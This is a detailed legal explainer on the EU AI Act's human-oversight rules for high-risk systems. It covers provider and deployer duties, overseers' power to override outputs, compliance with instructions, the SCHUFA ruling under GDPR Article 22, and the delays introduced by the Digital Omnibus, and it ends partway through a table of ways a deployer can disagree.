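# Human oversight and deployer liability under the EU AI Act: can a deployer disagree with a high-risk AI system or its instructions without being held responsible?

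## Who is responsible for what when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans nine practices, barely regulates most AI systems, and reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It divides these duties between the organisation that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. The organisation that uses the system must appoint people to oversee it. Those people may think the system has got a case wrong, or their employer may think the maker's instructions are wrong. Whether either can act on that view without being held responsible depends first on who holds which role.

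### Provider, deployer and overseer

If an employer buys software to rank job applicants, the company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The employer is the deployer, which the Act defines as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional activity. Article 3 contains both definitions, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. An employer that builds its own ranking software and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. A recruiter on the employer's staff is neither, because they work under the employer's authority. A self-employed headhunter who uses the software alone is a deployer, because the definition covers individuals as well as companies.

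Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The Act has no noun for this third role, so this report calls such a person an "overseer". In the example, the overseer is the recruiter who looks at the ranking and decides whom to invite, provided the employer has given the recruiter that task and the authority to carry it out.

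A system's intended purpose is the use the provider means it to serve, including the context and conditions of use. The instructions for use are the information the provider gives the deployer about that purpose and about proper use. The provider's sales material, promotional statements and technical documentation also help define the intended purpose. If a vendor's manual limits the software to recruitment for office jobs but its brochure recommends it for hiring nurses, the vendor has not clearly excluded nurse recruitment from the intended purpose.

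### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second applies if the system's use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting software for recruitment among its examples.

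The European Commission's draft guidance on employment describes a tool very close to the one in the example. It scores candidates and gives recruiters lists, such as a top five, which they are free to review, override or supplement. The Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input for the decision and could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities.

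An employer cannot avoid the rules by pointing out that a human makes the final choice. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. According to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot claim the exemption based on human oversight alone, because oversight does not change what the system is for. Oversight can only help show that one of the conditions in Article 6(3) applies.

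### Why most duties fall on the provider

A comparison of Articles 16 and 26 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the provider has to do most of the work. The provider must make the system meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, keep documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, register the system where the Act requires it, and correct faults that appear later. The employer in the example has fewer obligations. It must take measures to use the software in accordance with the instructions, appoint competent overseers, ensure that any input data under its control is relevant and representative, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the system. It must also report serious incidents and cooperate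 with the authorities.

This division comes from EU product safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the first draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision that supplies standard clauses for product safety laws. The conformity assessment and the market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce the rules) come from the same tradition. Under that model, the legislature writes requirements in general terms and standards bodies turn them into technical detail. The manufacturer then checks its own product against the requirements, declares that it conforms and puts it on sale. The authority mostly acts afterwards, by inspecting products already on the market.

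An outside body must take part in the check for some products, but not for most Annex III systems. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, limits outside assessment within Annex III to biometric systems. The company that sells the CV-ranking software therefore assesses it itself.

It makes sense to place most of the duties on the provider, which chose the training data and the design and can repair a fault once for every customer. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants usually cannot see why it placed one above another. But the employer decides which applicants to include, how far down the list anyone reads, and whether a low rank leads to a second look or an automatic rejection. Much of the harm that such a system can do arises from those choices, which is why the Act gives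 deployers duties of their own instead of treating them like consumers.

This split also invites each side to blame the other. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted this when they discussed the draft Act's ban on social scoring. They expected vendors to blame their customers for bad outcomes, and customers to reply that the score had never fully determined the decision. They feared that no one would end up clearly liable. They were writing about a prohibited practice in an early draft, but a software company and an employer could make the same two excuses.

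Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system so that it remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case matters for employers who use general chatbots. If an employer uses a chatbot to rank CVs even though its maker has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the provider's duties. If the maker has also clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, the maker need not hand over its documentation or otherwise help.

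The result changes if the maker markets the chatbot for almost any task. On the European Commission's reading, the intended purpose then includes high-risk uses, even if the terms of service forbid them, when the rest of the marketing invites them. The maker is then the provider and the employer remains a deployer. Hogan Lovells call this reading "a very significant expansion" of the rules. An employer's position can therefore depend on documents that the maker wrote.

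### Two kinds of disagreement, three kinds of responsibility

An overseer can disagree with an output, which is what the system produces in a given case, such as an applicant's place in the ranking. A recruiter who invites the person ranked 212th overrides the system based on a judgement about that one applicant, and the software keeps working as before.

Disagreement with the instructions is usually a matter for management, and it affects every case. Suppose the provider's manual requires a second person to review each rejection, and the employer drops the review because it takes too long. The employer has departed from the instructions, even if nobody ever disputes a ranking. A recruiter can also reject an output and ignore an instruction in one act, if the manual requires overseers to record their reasons for departing from a ranking and the recruiter overrides one without doing so.

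"Being held responsible" can also mean different things. It may mean an administrative fine, which a public authority can impose for a breach of the Act even if nobody was harmed. It may mean compensation, which a court orders for someone who suffered harm. The basis for compensation is not the Act but product liability law, national rules on fault, or contract. Or it may mean that the individual employee takes the blame, through a warning, a lost promotion or dismissal. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and a few others in the supply chain but not a deployer's staff. National employment law largely determines what an employer may do to a recruiter, and Article 2(11) lets member states give workers further protection when their employers use AI, and allow collective agreements that do so.

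Because the Act provides for overseers who can override an output, an employer is unlikely to be fined merely because a recruiter did so. An applicant whom the recruiter passed over may still claim compensation if the choice was discriminatory, and the employer may still reprimand the recruiter for a poor hire. The employer runs a greater risk of a fine if it drops a review that the instructions require. It may be fined even if every applicant was treated fairly, because the duty to take measures to follow the instructions does not depend on harm. A claim for compensation, however, requires someone who suffered a loss. The employer also has much less reason to reprimand a recruiter who merely worked under the new procedure than one who skipped the review against orders.

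### When the rules apply

Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the start dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the CV-ranking software, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities.

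Once the Official Journal has published a harmonised standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

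The Omnibus did not touch Article 14, on human oversight, or Article 26, on the duties of deployers. It did change some of the law around them:

- Article 4 formerly obliged providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support it, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lewis Silkin (2026) point out that the stricter demand for competent and trained overseers in Article 26(2) remains.
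- Article 25 now spells out what an original provider owes to a deployer that has become a provider: documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A breach of that duty can now bring a fine.
- Under a new Article 2(13) the Commission can limit certain duties, Article 14 included, for AI in regulated products whose own safety law protects people at least as well. Article 26 lies outside that power, and so do Annex III systems.
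- AI in machinery has left the Act's high-risk regime almost entirely, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

The Commission must now also issue guidelines on Article 26. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, but in them it announced separate guidance on the obligations of providers and deployers. None of this guidance binds the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

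No authority can fine the employer in the example for a breach of Article 26 until December 2027. Data protection, discrimination and employment law still apply to the employer's hiring today.

Many systems will stay outside the rules even after that date. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market before the rules start only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers a type and model rather than individual copies, so one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later sales of the same product. A CV-ranking product first sold in early 2027 could therefore find new customers in 2029 without the high-risk duties binding either its maker or the employers who use it. It is unclear how long a software company can go without making a significant design change, and the Omnibus does not define one. Providers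 and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

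## What may an overseer do with an output the system gives?

In principle, an overseer may reject any output. Article 14 requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers disregard, override or reverse its output, or decline to use the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to give them the authority they need. Neither article obliges an overseer to reject a wrong output or protects anyone who rejects a correct one.

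### What the provider has to design

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain once the provider has met the Act's other technical requirements, such as those on accuracy and record-keeping. The risks covered include those from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, if the manual tells recruiters to read the whole ranking, but the provider can foresee that busy ones will treat the top ten as an automatic cut-off, its oversight measures have to allow for that misuse.

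The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, such as a screen that shows why an applicant scored low and a control for changing the result. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second person's review of each rejection. Article 14(3) allows either or both, if they suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider must identify even the deployer's measures before the system goes on sale. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) warn that a provider who chooses the wrong measures, or builds them badly, directly restricts what the deployer can oversee. They were commenting on the provisional agreement of early 2024, whose wording on these points is close to the final text.

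Article 14 does not generally specify when a person must review an output. In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission suggested that some outputs might take effect only after a human had reviewed and validated them, but Griesel and Matschak found no such general rule in the agreed text, nor any rules on how often people must check. They compared the text with three models from the expert group that advised the Commission. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision. A human "on the loop" can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it. The power to override in Article 14 comes from the human-in-command model. Ranking software that sends rejections automatically could therefore satisfy Article 14 if somebody monitors it and can reverse the rejections, although data protection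 law may still forbid the practice.

### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of the tools and methods available;
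- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Overseers need a proper understanding of the system but not a complete one, which Griesel and Matschak consider hardly feasible for partly autonomous systems. The Act does not specify how the provider should explain an output. They think an explanation that only a machine can read would probably not be enough, but an older interpretation method might be if it still gives correct results. A recruiter often needs to know something quite basic, such as what a score measures. A score of 62 could mean that an applicant did better than 62% of the others, or that the software found 62% of the required skills in the CV. A recruiter who confuses the two has no sound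 basis for agreeing or disagreeing with the score.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They fear that providers will treat the duty concerning this bias as a matter of notification and add a warning to the manual. They think this is not enough, because Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, so the measures should make over-reliance less likely. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but tiredness, workload, training and accountability for results also affect how far people defer to a machine, and the employer controls most of these.

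The fourth ability covers four acts. A recruiter who sets the ranking aside for one vacancy and reads every CV has declined to use the system. One who keeps the ranking on screen but gives it no weight has disregarded it. One who moves the applicant from 212th place onto the shortlist has overridden the output, and one who withdraws a rejection already sent has reversed it. The system must be designed to allow reversal, since a recruiter cannot withdraw a rejection if the software has deleted the application.

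Stopping the system affects every case it is handling. Pausing CV ranking does little harm, but in an example from Griesel and Matschak, switching off software that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal. The stop procedure must therefore bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Griesel and Matschak regretted that lawmakers had dropped a broader exception proposed by Parliament for cases in which human interference would increase the risk.

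### No duty to override and no immunity

The provider must supply the system in a way that gives overseers all five abilities. If the software gives recruiters no way to depart from a ranking, the provider has breached Article 14. But if recruiters can depart from it and one of them leaves an obvious error alone, neither the recruiter nor the employer has breached that article. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* supports this reading, stating that the system should help overseers make informed decisions "if, when and how to intervene". Recitals explain a law without creating duties, but this one plainly leaves the choice to the overseer.

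Other rules can still make it unlawful to follow an output. An employer that rejects applicants because of a discriminatory ranking may breach discrimination law. The recruiter's unused power to override the ranking is no defence and, if anything, makes the employer's position worse, because someone could have corrected the result. Article 26(5) can also require a deployer to suspend a system that may present a risk, but that duty concerns continued use of the system, not the decision about an individual applicant.

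Article 14 does not protect a person who overrides an output. For example, it does not shield a recruiter who acts in good faith from a reprimand, or the employer from a claim by the applicant who lost a place on the shortlist. In law, the result of an override is the employer's decision, and courts will judge it as they would a decision made without software. Article 14 also does not require a good reason for an override. A recruiter who moves a friend's son up the list uses the same control as one who corrects a misread CV. Only the correction serves the aim of Article 14(2), but favouritism is a matter for other law and the employer's own rules.

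The lack of protection matters because people can also override too often. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 names only over-reliance, which might be a deliberate choice to tolerate some human error as long as the decision does not pass to the machine. A provider worried about its compliance then has an incentive to design software that encourages overseers to reject outputs. The deployer and the people it makes decisions about, rather than the provider, would bear the consequences of unnecessary rejections. A mistaken override can violate those people's rights just as a mistaken output can.

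### How much authority is enough?

Article 26(2) requires the overseer to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which an employee needs to use the ability to override. For example, a recruiter lacks authority if the employer forbids anyone to press the override button, and the button is then of little use.

The Act requires overseers to have the necessary authority but does not define it. According to Griesel and Matschak, the expert group's guidelines also require overseers to have the authority to exercise oversight in line with their particular assignment. The authority they need therefore depends on the task. If the employer makes a recruiter responsible for overseeing individual rankings, the recruiter must be able to depart from a ranking.

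Many employers will want a manager to approve each override, and nothing in the Act expressly prohibits this. Article 26(3), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Article 26(2) uses the plural "natural persons", so a deployer can divide the work. But if the recruiter may only propose an override and the manager decides, the manager holds the power described in Article 14(4). The manager is then an overseer too, and needs the competence and training to judge the case.

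No court has yet interpreted these words. The best reading is that an approval step is lawful if a competent person can still reject the output "in any particular situation", and before it is too late. An arrangement would fail that test if the manager refuses every request by policy, or if the software sends rejections overnight, the manager replies three days later and nobody can withdraw the rejections. The time available differs greatly between systems. Annex III includes software that sets priorities among emergency calls, and a dispatcher who has to find a supervisor before sending an ambulance may in practice be unable to override it.

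Approval rules are harder to assess when they apply in only one direction. If a recruiter needs a signature to depart from the ranking but not to follow it, following it is easier. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should define the competence, training and support that Article 26(2) requires. On that reading, which they call plausible rather than certain, deployers must also make overseers aware of automation bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. An employer that makes it harder to reject the ranking than to accept it would be working against that duty. It could reduce the problem by also requiring managers to check a sample of the accepted rankings.

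Support matters for the same reason. A recruiter who has twenty seconds for each application may have full authority to override the system but no real chance of finding a reason to. Laux and Ruschemeier include workload distribution among the measures that can make over-reliance less likely, even though it doesn't make anyone more aware of over-reliance.

### Can anyone forbid overrides?

Instructions that forbid all overrides would contradict Article 14(4)(d), because they would deny overseers an ability the provider must give them. An override control that works on the screen does not enable people to override, in any ordinary sense, if the manual forbids them to use it. A provider might still prefer its customers to leave the rankings alone, since overrides make its product look unreliable and can distort the statistics it uses to measure performance.

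The provider's best counter-argument rests on the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Griesel and Matschak observe that the legislature did not explain these terms. They also doubt that humans are always better than machines at decisions that require great precision or must be made under time pressure. A narrow restriction may therefore be lawful, such as an instruction not to switch off a monitoring system during surgery until a replacement is running. A general ban is much harder to defend, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, for which Griesel and Matschak expect the demands on oversight to be high. In recruitment, for example, it is hard to see a safety reason for preventing a recruiter from inviting one more applicant.

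Instructions can regulate overrides without forbidding them. A provider may tell the deployer to have overseers record their reasons or have a second person review certain overrides. Such rules are oversight measures of the kind that Article 14(3) leaves to the deployer, provided they are not so burdensome that overseers stop overriding the system.

The overseer may also depart from the provider's own benchmark for a good result. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose provider treats a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men for interview. The rates are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 75%, so the selection fails the provider's test. Yet selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably find the selection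 fair. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider's statistic does not bind the overseer, who should consider EU non-discrimination law instead. Courts applying that law have relied more on context than on fixed numerical thresholds. By the same logic, a selection that passes the 80% test may still be discriminatory, and the overseer may reject it.

An employer could also impose its own ban, for instance by telling recruiters always to invite the top ten and nobody else. This would leave the provider's design intact but deprive the recruiters of the authority that Article 26(2) requires. Article 26(3) would not permit the ban, because it leaves the employer free to organise how the provider's oversight measures are implemented, not to cancel them. The employer may, however, give the authority to a manager instead, if the manager has the right training, reviews the list and can change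 it.

### Stricter rules for biometric identification

For most high-risk uses, Article 14 does not require anyone to check an output before the deployer acts on it. It does for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), the oversight measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

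The reason given in the preamble is that a false match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. The preamble also keeps the procedure simple. The two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, one of them may operate the system, and an automatic log entry may be enough to record their checks.

The rule makes it harder to accept an output but not to reject one. If a camera system in a station identifies a passenger as a wanted person, and one of two reviewers does not see the resemblance, the deployer may not act on the match. The Act does not specify whether the deployer may then ask a third person. The words "at least two" seem to allow it, but a deployer that kept asking until two people confirmed the match would comply with the rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

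The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU law or the member state's law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the protection may be missing where people need it most.

Article 26(10) adds a protection that does not depend on that exception. It covers "post-remote" identification, in which police search recorded footage or other material after the event. When they use such a system in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, they need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They do not need it when they are first trying to work out who a possible suspect is, provided that they rely on objective facts that can be checked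 and that relate directly to the crime. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use.

Whether or not the police had to ask for authorisation, they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person "based solely on the output". The Act does not specify what else they need. A witness, or phone data that places the suspect at the scene, clearly adds to the output, but an officer's note that the system reported a match does not. A trained examiner's careful comparison of the two images is a less clear case, and a court will have to decide whether it is enough.

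### Human involvement does not change the classification

The software remains high-risk even when a recruiter has real power to override it, because its purpose stays the same. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats oversight as a requirement that follows from the high-risk classification.

What people do with the output matters only as evidence for the exemption from high-risk status in Article 6(3). Software that tidies the wording of an assessment a recruiter has already written might qualify, because it improves work a human has completed. Software that profiles applicants to rank them does not qualify, no matter how often recruiters depart from the ranking. The Commission would also assess connected modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting the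 ranking into several steps that each look harmless.

The Commission published these guidelines as a draft and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, would take comments until 23 July 2026 before formally adopting them. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### When the human counts in data protection law

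Under data protection law, by contrast, much depends on what the human does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies to hiring today, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

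Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Oversight under the AI Act, by contrast, operates whether or not the person asks for it.

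The leading case on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

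The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Because the lender drew "strongly" on the score, it played a determining role, and producing it already counted as the decision. Article 22 therefore prohibited producing the score unless one of the exceptions applied, and the prohibition holds even if the person concerned never invokes it.

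The judges were concerned that a gap in protection would leave a person refused a loan with no explanation of their credit score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency could treat its score as mere preparation and would not have to explain the logic behind it. The bank generally could not explain it either, because it did not have the information.

In the running example, the employer's formal power to override the software may not be enough. The lenders in the SCHUFA case were free to ignore a low score, but they almost never did. If a software company scores applicants on its own account and passes the results to employers who nearly always reject those with low scores, the arrangement looks much like SCHUFA's. By analogy, whether the power to override is enough depends on how often low-ranked applicants get a real chance. A recruiter who regularly rearranges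 the top ten but never looks at the rest of the list still lets the software reject everyone below tenth place.

The judgment leaves important points open. As a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behaved, so another case may depend on different evidence. The judges gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. They also based their argument about the gap in protection on a situation with three parties. An employer that runs the software itself both produces the ranking and makes the decision, so the question becomes whether the recruiter contributes enough for the decision not to rest "solely" on automated processing. Griesel and Matschak cite a commentary by Mazzini and Scalzo that compares the override in Article 14 with Article 22 GDPR and demands oversight that is "meaningful rather than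 just a token gesture", but neither law sets a numerical threshold for this.

The employer therefore has its own reason to want overrides. A record of recruiters reading low-ranked applications and sometimes inviting the applicants is evidence that humans make the decisions. An employer that discourages overrides for fear of blame weakens that evidence and makes it more likely that the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

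The Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The change would make clear that the exceptions can cover an automated decision even if a human could have taken it. It would not change the meaning of "solely", but it would make it easier to decide without a human, for example by arguing that automated selection is necessary for entering into a contract. The digital rights network EDRi opposed the change, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a first compromise text among the member states appeared to have removed it.

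The bill is still some way from adoption. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) reported that disagreement over the bill's content had delayed a vote planned for 29 June. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it in the SCHUFA judgment.

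## Must a deployer follow the provider's instructions, and does doing so protect it from fines?

A deployer must take measures to follow the provider's instructions, but doing so does not by itself protect it from a fine. The instructions cover only part of what Article 26 requires, and the deployer must stop using the system if using it as instructed may endanger people or their rights. The provider must design the software so that a recruiter, for example, can reject its ranking of candidates. But an employer that disagrees with the instructions has no general power to rewrite them, so its liability depends on what it does about the disagreement.

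### What the instructions must contain

Article 13, in the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* page, requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. They must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's capabilities and limits, including its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, anything likely to affect that accuracy, and known or foreseeable risks;
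- where relevant, how well it performs for particular groups, what input data it needs and how to interpret its output;
- any later changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of the conformity assessment;
- the human oversight measures;
- the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and read its logs.

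Much of this is information that gives the employer nothing to carry out, such as an accuracy figure of 87%. The employer does have instructions to follow if the manual restricts the software to CVs in German or requires a second person to review each rejection. The duty to follow the instructions therefore matters mainly for the intended purpose, the input data, the oversight measures and maintenance.

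The Act's list of what instructions for use must contain is a minimum, and a provider can add to it. A provider might require its customers to buy its training course, or forbid them to publish error rates. If the Act required deployers to follow every sentence in a manual, a private company could write rules that public authorities would then enforce with fines. The Act's definition of instructions for use suggests a narrower duty, because it centres on the system's intended purpose and proper use. A ban on publishing error rates concerns neither. The provider might still sue for breach of contract, but an authority would have little reason to treat the publication as a breach of the Act.

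### A duty to take measures

Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system as instructed. Suppose the employer has trained its recruiters, the software reminds them of the second review, and a manager checks a sample every month. A recruiter who once skips the review has departed from the instructions, but the employer has probably not breached Article 26(1). The word "appropriate" would add nothing if every slip proved that the measures had failed to "ensure" correct use.

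Management cannot use the same argument to defend its own decision to drop the review, because an employer that has decided not to follow an instruction has taken no measures to follow it.

Under Article 26(3), the duty to follow the provider's instructions does not override the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law. If a vendor instructs employers to keep every rejected CV for five years, but data protection law requires them to delete the CVs much sooner, the employer must follow data protection law. The Act has no express rule for such a conflict, but it would be odd for one authority to fine the employer for deleting the CVs when another could fine it for keeping them.

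The same paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. If the manual requires a second review, the employer can choose the reviewer and have the work done in daily batches. The answer is less clear if the manual requires a reviewer with a human resources qualification who responds within 24 hours, and the employer uses an experienced line manager who takes two days. The employer has departed from the wording, but it is also organising its own staff. A sensible test is whether the change weakens the review. The two-day wait does no harm unless the software sends the rejection before the reviewer responds.

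Article 26(3) gives the employer this freedom only for oversight measures, not for input data, maintenance or the purpose for which it uses the software.

### When the deployer has to disagree

An employer can follow the provider's instructions fully and still breach Article 26. Its duties to inform applicants, keep logs, appoint competent overseers and use suitable input data apply whether or not the instructions mention them. For example, if a faulty scanner drops the second page of every paper CV, the employer must deal with the problem even if the instructions don't cover scanners.

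Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider. If the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may result in a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must suspend its use of the system.

The Act takes its concept of risk from EU product law. A system presents a risk if it has the potential to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose and foreseeable use. A few misread CVs would not normally be enough. But nobody needs to have been harmed, and the deployer does not need proof, only a reason to think that the risk *may* arise.

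Suppose recruiters keep overriding low scores for applicants who took parental leave, and a check reveals that the software deducts points for any gap in employment. The manual doesn't mention gaps, and the recruiters have followed every step in it. The employer now has reason to think that using the software as instructed may disadvantage women. If it carries on, it breaches Article 26(5), even if the vendor says the software is working as designed, because the duty depends on what the employer has reason to think.

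The employer must therefore disagree, and Article 26(5) requires it to do so by suspending use of "that system". The text does not offer the option of keeping the ranking and telling recruiters to ignore the deduction. Suspending the system only for the affected vacancies may be enough if the employer can separate them reliably, but the wording does not provide for a partial suspension. It also does not specify when the suspension ends, so an employer that resumes use after a software update does so on its own judgement.

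The duty to suspend applies to risks from use *in accordance with the instructions*. A deployer that creates a danger by ignoring the instructions is already in breach of Article 26(1) and has to correct its own practice. In either case, the deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. The provision mentions only monitoring, so it is doubtful whether it also replaces the duty to suspend use. Public authorities have an additional duty under Article 26(8). If they find that a system they plan to use is missing from the EU database where it should appear, they may not use it, regardless of its instructions.

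### A fairness threshold in the manual

The deployer monitors the system on the basis of the instructions, so the provider's figures become a benchmark. Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example shows the limits of this benchmark. Three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants are selected, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% threshold.

No selection of seven people from the two groups of ten could have met the threshold, because the closest possible split is three to four. A recruiter who treated the threshold as binding would have to invite an eighth person or drop one. Choosing that person because of their sex could itself be unlawful discrimination.

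The same percentages are much stronger evidence against chance in a large pool. If the software selects 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A result can also pass the threshold when chance is a poor explanation for the gap. For example, selecting 320 of the women and 400 of the men would give a ratio of exactly 80%, which is just enough to pass.

The overseer must therefore judge the selection by non-discrimination law, as Laux and Ruschemeier conclude. The overseer needs to check which applicants the software left out, which criteria lowered their scores, and whether those criteria matter for the job. If the software marks applicants down for part-time work, which more women than men do, the result may be indirect discrimination whatever the ratio of men to women selected, unless the employer can justify the criterion.

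A recruiter who finds the shortlist of three women and four men fair has not disobeyed the manual, because the 80% figure describes how the provider measures performance. The figure still matters for monitoring, because the provider in the example also stated that it expected the system to stay within the threshold for every group. If the employer finds ratios of 75% month after month, the system is not performing as described, and the employer should tell the provider even if its recruiters considered each shortlist fair. If the employer suspects discrimination, it may also have to suspend the system.

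### Five ways to disagree

The consequences of a disagreement depend on what the employer does about it.

| What the employer does | Example | Position under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects one output | A recruiter invites the applicant in 212th place | Article 14 provides for this; the recruiter must still follow any procedure in the manual |
| Rejects a whole class of outputs | Recruiters ignore every score for applicants with foreign degrees | Usually compatible with the instructions, but the reason may trigger Article 26(5) |
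| Changes a setting within the documented range | The manual allows a shortlist cut-off between 50 and 80 points, and the employer lowers it from 70 to 60 | Follows the instructions |
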